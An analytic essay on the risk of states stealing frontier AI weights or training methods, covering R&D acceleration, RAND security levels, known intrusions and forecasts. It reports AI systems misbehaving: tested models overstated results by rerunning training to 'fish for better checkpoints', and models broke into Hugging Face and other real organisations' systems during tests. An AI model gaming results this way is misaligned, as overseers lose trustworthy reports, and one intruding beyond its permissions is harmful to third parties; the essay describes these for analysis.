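The research group METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up work at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and it may not apply to research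 with less clear goals.

This is far below the fivefold speed-up in Banerjee's example, but a smaller one would still matter. Suppose a country's developers could work at 1.7 times their unaided speed with a stolen model, and 1.3 times with their own models. Over nine months, the stolen model would give them 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 more months' worth of unaided work than their own models would.

The acceleration is also harder to see from outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared. The faster trend is clear only when unreleased models are included. A foreign government may therefore underestimate what it could steal, or may want spies inside the companies because it can't judge their progress from their products.

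Models have done much less well in independent tests of whether they can do research alone. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test that gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training. Their methods were compared with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous assessment, but only 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable's method did not improve performance.

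Both models also overstated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable's working notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that appeared to know the human method still fell short of it, which suggests that they have trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them. The test covered only one invention, so the models might do better or worse on others.

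*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar pattern. It gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Inside OpenAI and Anthropic, skilled researchers choose the problems, give agents the parts they do well and check the results. The independent tests removed most of that human direction. A stolen model would therefore help a country that already has good AI researchers, such as China, much more than one that hoped the model would replace them.

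It would also take a lot of computing power. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Giving 1,000 researchers the median amount would cost $2.4 million a day at those prices, and the researchers would still need chips for their experiments.

A shortage of chips limits what a thief can achieve, even with a model that does most of the research. Suppose the leading country has such a model and can use it to train a better one in four months, then a far superior one in another four. A rival with a fifth of the computing power, roughly China's share relative to the United States by Elbaum's figures, would need 20 months for each step if computing power were the only limit. A rival that stole the first model would still be behind, because it would take 40 months to do what the leader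 does in eight. But if it would otherwise have needed 18 months to build the first model, theft would cut its total time from 58 months to 40.

If the leader discovered the theft, it might also respond by tightening its security and speeding up its own research, leaving the thief further behind than these figures suggest. A thief would have to weigh this risk against the months the theft would save.

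### Weights or training methods

A spy inside an AI company might have to choose between stealing the weights and stealing the methods used to produce them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that both needed much better protection. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that within a few years AGI secrets would be the United States' most important defence secrets, comparable to the blueprints of its newest bombers and submarines. He argued that the trillions of dollars America invested would not matter if China could steal the finished model or the key technical breakthroughs.

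Aschenbrenner thought model weights and the methods for building models became important to protect at different times. Stealing the weights of GPT-4 would not have mattered much, because better models would soon replace it. The weights of an AGI would matter enormously, but nobody had built one yet. He believed developers were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI, so in 2024 protecting those methods was more urgent.

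A method can remain useful through several generations of models. Epoch AI estimates that better methods halved the computing needed for the same language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still holds, a developer whose methods are eight months out of date could double the effect of its chips by learning the current ones. For a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power, that would be like having two-fifths. Stolen weights don't reduce the computing needed for the next training run in this way, unless the model helps with the research.

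Developers evidently value their methods highly. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's findings before publication. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the removed information "could accelerate other AI developers". A company might also want to hide embarrassing facts, but METR was free to share its unflattering main conclusions about risk.

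Methods are also harder to protect than weights. RAND's report on algorithmic insights points out that a company can keep its weights in one place and secure them, while its insights are spread out. An employee might know one important technique and pass it on without copying a file. A thief may struggle to collect all of the methods, because a complete training process involves the work of many teams and some of it is tacit knowledge. But unlike half of the weights, which wouldn't work, half of the methods could still be very useful.

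Some critics doubt that even AGI weights would be as decisive as Aschenbrenner expects. They compare AI to electricity, which every weapons factory needs but no government tries to keep secret. On this view, a general-purpose model gives an armed force an advantage only when combined with secret data, tools and procedures, so a government can guard those and leave the model itself to private companies. This is a good argument against treating every model like a nuclear secret, but it is less reassuring about theft by an intelligence service, which already has secret data and tools of its own.

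The potential value of stolen weights also depends on whether the competition has an end. Toner told Wiblin that people who speak of a race to AGI often assume that the first country to build self-improving AI will win for good. If that is right, a copy stolen at the critical moment could be worth more than any collection of methods. Toner thinks this is far from clear. AI might instead keep improving while countries put it to more and more uses, without any of them ever winning. Each stolen model would then be out of date within months, and a state would gain more from methods that helped its developers keep up.

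Whether weights or methods are the better target also depends on who will use them. Hackers and analysts need a working model, while AI companies gain more from methods. A model that speeds up AI research would be valuable to both groups, because the hackers and analysts could use it immediately and the companies could use it to help develop their own methods.

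## Has a state tried, and would the public know?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no theft of such weights by anyone, and none seems to have come to light in the year since. Some evidence suggests that state-linked hackers have tried to get into AI companies, but it doesn't show that they wanted weights.

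### Suspected state hackers

The clearest sign of interest dates from 2024. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a group it suspected of being based in China had targeted its employees without success. In May, the security company Proofpoint had described a similar campaign against a handful of Americans who worked on AI, and thought the likely aim was to get non-public information about generative AI. That information could be training methods or business plans as easily as model weights, and neither company showed that a government had ordered the attacks.

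Russian spies got further at Microsoft, which ran OpenAI's models in its data centres. Microsoft announced in January 2024 that the Russian group Midnight Blizzard had read some senior leaders' emails, and in March that the group had also accessed some of its source code. According to Microsoft, the hackers first looked for what the company knew about them. This gives the sceptic a little support, since the spies were inside a company with close ties to frontier AI and were apparently looking for something else. But the models of early 2024 were much less useful to a spy than those of late 2026.

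In June 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers affiliated with China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies in general over the past year, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. China has historically denied accusations of cyber-espionage.

### Other intrusions

The other known intrusions at AI companies had different causes. The table leaves out Linwei Ding, who copied documents from his employer without having to break in.

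| Date | Company | Who got in | What they reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker, apparently acting alone | Private information about its technology |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Contractors at outside suppliers | Use of Mythos Preview, but not its weights |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | OpenAI's own models, during a test | Parts of its infrastructure |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Security researchers | Private software code |

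*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online essay, recounts a 2023 case in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI told its staff that spring but did not tell the public, who learned of it from the *New York Times* in July 2024. The company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

In the April 2026 case, a few contractors who labelled data for Anthropic used models without permission. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and ended the access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could query the model but not copy it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes an unauthorised group that gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's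 limited release. It is unclear whether this was the same incident.

The researchers who reached OpenAI's private code worked for Hacktron AI, a security company. They reported the weaknesses to OpenAI, which fixed them and paid a $6,500 reward, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). A hostile intelligence service with a much larger budget might have got as far. Private code could also help a thief who wanted training methods.

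The intrusion at Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to identify an attacker. The company announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Without OpenAI's admission, some people might have blamed a state.

None of these cases involved a known criminal gang, and nobody in the table is known to have taken model weights. However, the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked online in March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

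### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale rates the security of a developer's weights by the strongest attacker the developer could probably withstand. The sums are what such an attacker might spend on one operation.

| Level | Attacker the developer could withstand | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
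| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Levels 4 and 5 both concern states and differ mainly in how much the state wants the weights. This matters for step 3 of the sceptical argument, which holds that weights rank low as targets. A low ranking would protect a level-4 company, because a state would have to make the theft a top priority to succeed. It would protect a level-3 company much less, because a standard operation might be enough.

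### The *Financial Times* report

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. It cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its request for comment.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because an outsider can miss a company's secret defences, though an outsider can also miss weaknesses. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully" at level 3 and well below what they would need against China.

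Anthropic also acknowledges in its own documents that it could not reliably stop a capable state. In its February 2026 risk report, it said that it designed its protections to stop most attackers, such as criminals and corporate spies. It put state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company "explicitly out of scope", along with sophisticated insiders. According to a blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August edition kept these exclusions and added that no frontier developer could yet withstand such attackers. The dispute is therefore about whether Anthropic is at level 3 or slightly below it, and nobody involved says that it has reached level 4.

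The August report also disclosed a model that Anthropic planned to use only internally, so a foreign state could not get it without stealing it. The model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi considers the same level of protection inadequate for it.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, by Mehta, reports Rosen as saying that better security would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models, a serious drawback for companies in close competition. *AI Security Priorities* calls protecting weights from the strongest adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

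Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder because it is using more computing sites, some with weaker security than others, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. It also expects states to want the weights more as it makes distillation and anonymous access more difficult. The company's forecast is not evidence that any state has changed its plans, but it makes sense, because states have more reason to steal weights when the alternatives are harder to use.

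In a second newspaper report on 4 December, the *New York Times* cited American officials as saying that hackers with ties to China were suspected of using an AI tool to breach several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify this report either. If it is correct, the same hackers could probably threaten a company whose defences are designed to stop criminals.

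### What the silence proves

The public can learn of a theft only if somebody notices it and the news gets out. If the developer or a government had a 50% chance of noticing a theft, and a noticed theft had a 40% chance of becoming public, the public would hear of 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of thefts.

Suppose someone who hasn't looked at the record thinks there is an even chance that a state has stolen frontier weights. In 100 possible histories that fit this belief, a theft happens in 50, and the public hears about it in 10 of those. There has been no news of a theft, which rules out those 10 and leaves 40 histories with a secret theft and 50 with no theft. A theft happened in 40 of the remaining 90, so a year or more of silence has lowered the probability only from 50% to 44%.

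In general, if *p* is the probability of theft before looking at the record and *q* is the chance that a theft would have become public, the probability after hearing nothing is:

**p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q)**

The table shows the result for other starting points.

| Probability before | 20% of thefts become public | 50% become public | 80% become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
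| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% |

The lack of public reports of theft is strong evidence against it only if most thefts would become public. A sceptic who initially puts the probability of theft at 10% should still think it unlikely, but mainly for the reasons behind that estimate. Someone who starts at 50% can't treat the lack of reports as a sign of a successful cover-up, because it always lowers the probability of theft at least slightly.

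Victims do not always notice intrusions. During tests in 2026, three of Anthropic's models got into the systems of three real organisations by mistake, and two of the three organisations did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Three is a tiny sample, and these organisations may have had weaker security than a frontier developer. But Anthropic has also been slow to notice some of its own problems. It learned about the contractors only from a tip, and for eleven months it did not notice that its biological safeguards were switched off for some suppliers.

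Stealing weights should be easier to notice than reading a few emails. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its most sensitive systems, partly so that a large transfer will stand out. It also requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. A developer might therefore notice a theft of weights more often than the other incidents suggest, although a skilled state service would plan for such precautions.

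It is harder to say whether the news would get out. A developer might keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors or helping other thieves. A government might not want the thief to learn how it had found out. However, in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly named six Chinese companies over distillation, and accused them only of copying models' outputs, not of stealing weights. If officials had known of a theft of weights by China and felt free to discuss it, they would probably have done so then. This is a reason to put the chance of publicity somewhat above one in five, at least for thefts by China before that date.

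The chance that the public would know also depends on how much time has passed. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI more than a year after it happened. The lack of public reports as of December 2026 is therefore better evidence about 2024 than about the past few months. The models with the most valuable cyber abilities appeared in 2026, so this evidence is weakest for the period when a state had the most reason to steal.

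The lack of publicly known thefts is also stronger evidence against many thefts than against one. If each theft has a one-in-five chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that five thefts would all stay secret is 0.8^5, or about 33%. For ten thefts it is about 11%. So states have probably not been stealing frontier weights routinely, but they could easily have done it once.

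Failed attempts are even less likely to become public. A company that stops an intruder early may never find out what the intruder wanted, and it has little reason to publish the details. The lack of a confirmed attempt to steal weights is therefore very weak evidence that states have not tried.

### Forecasts

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that without much better security, key breakthroughs on the way to AGI would leak to China's government within 12 to 24 months. He was referring to methods, not model weights. That period ended in June 2026 with no public case of Chinese intelligence obtaining such methods. But methods can leak in a conversation, so the prediction may have come true without the public knowing.

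The best-known forecast of weight theft is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Its leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, has reached RAND's security level 3 by mid-2026. Chinese leaders think they can steal its weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. They must decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, a model that greatly speeds up AI research. OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House.

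That date is still two months away. The scenario's security forecast has been accurate so far, since the *Financial Times* puts the real companies at or just below level 3 near the end of 2026. Its account of the Chinese leaders' choice also suggests that a state expecting only one chance may be waiting, which would explain the silence without a cover-up or a lack of interest. The scenario shows how a theft could happen, but a story with a particular date is a poor guide to how likely one is.

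The post on DeepSeek's success sets no date for the Chinese thefts it predicts, so no amount of silence could prove it wrong.

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was 90% sure that there were Chinese spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Malayalam-language story in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Coxon has worked inside one of the companies, but this is still one person's estimate. It also isn't an estimate of weight theft, because a spy on the staff could be there to learn training methods and might never get access to the weights.

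Forecasts of this kind are hard to score, and prediction markets can't fully solve the problem. Bets can only be settled on public evidence, so a market on state theft would be a market on publicly confirmed theft. If only one theft in five becomes public, a market price of 10% would be consistent with a 50% chance of theft, and even a price of 2% would be consistent with a 10% chance.
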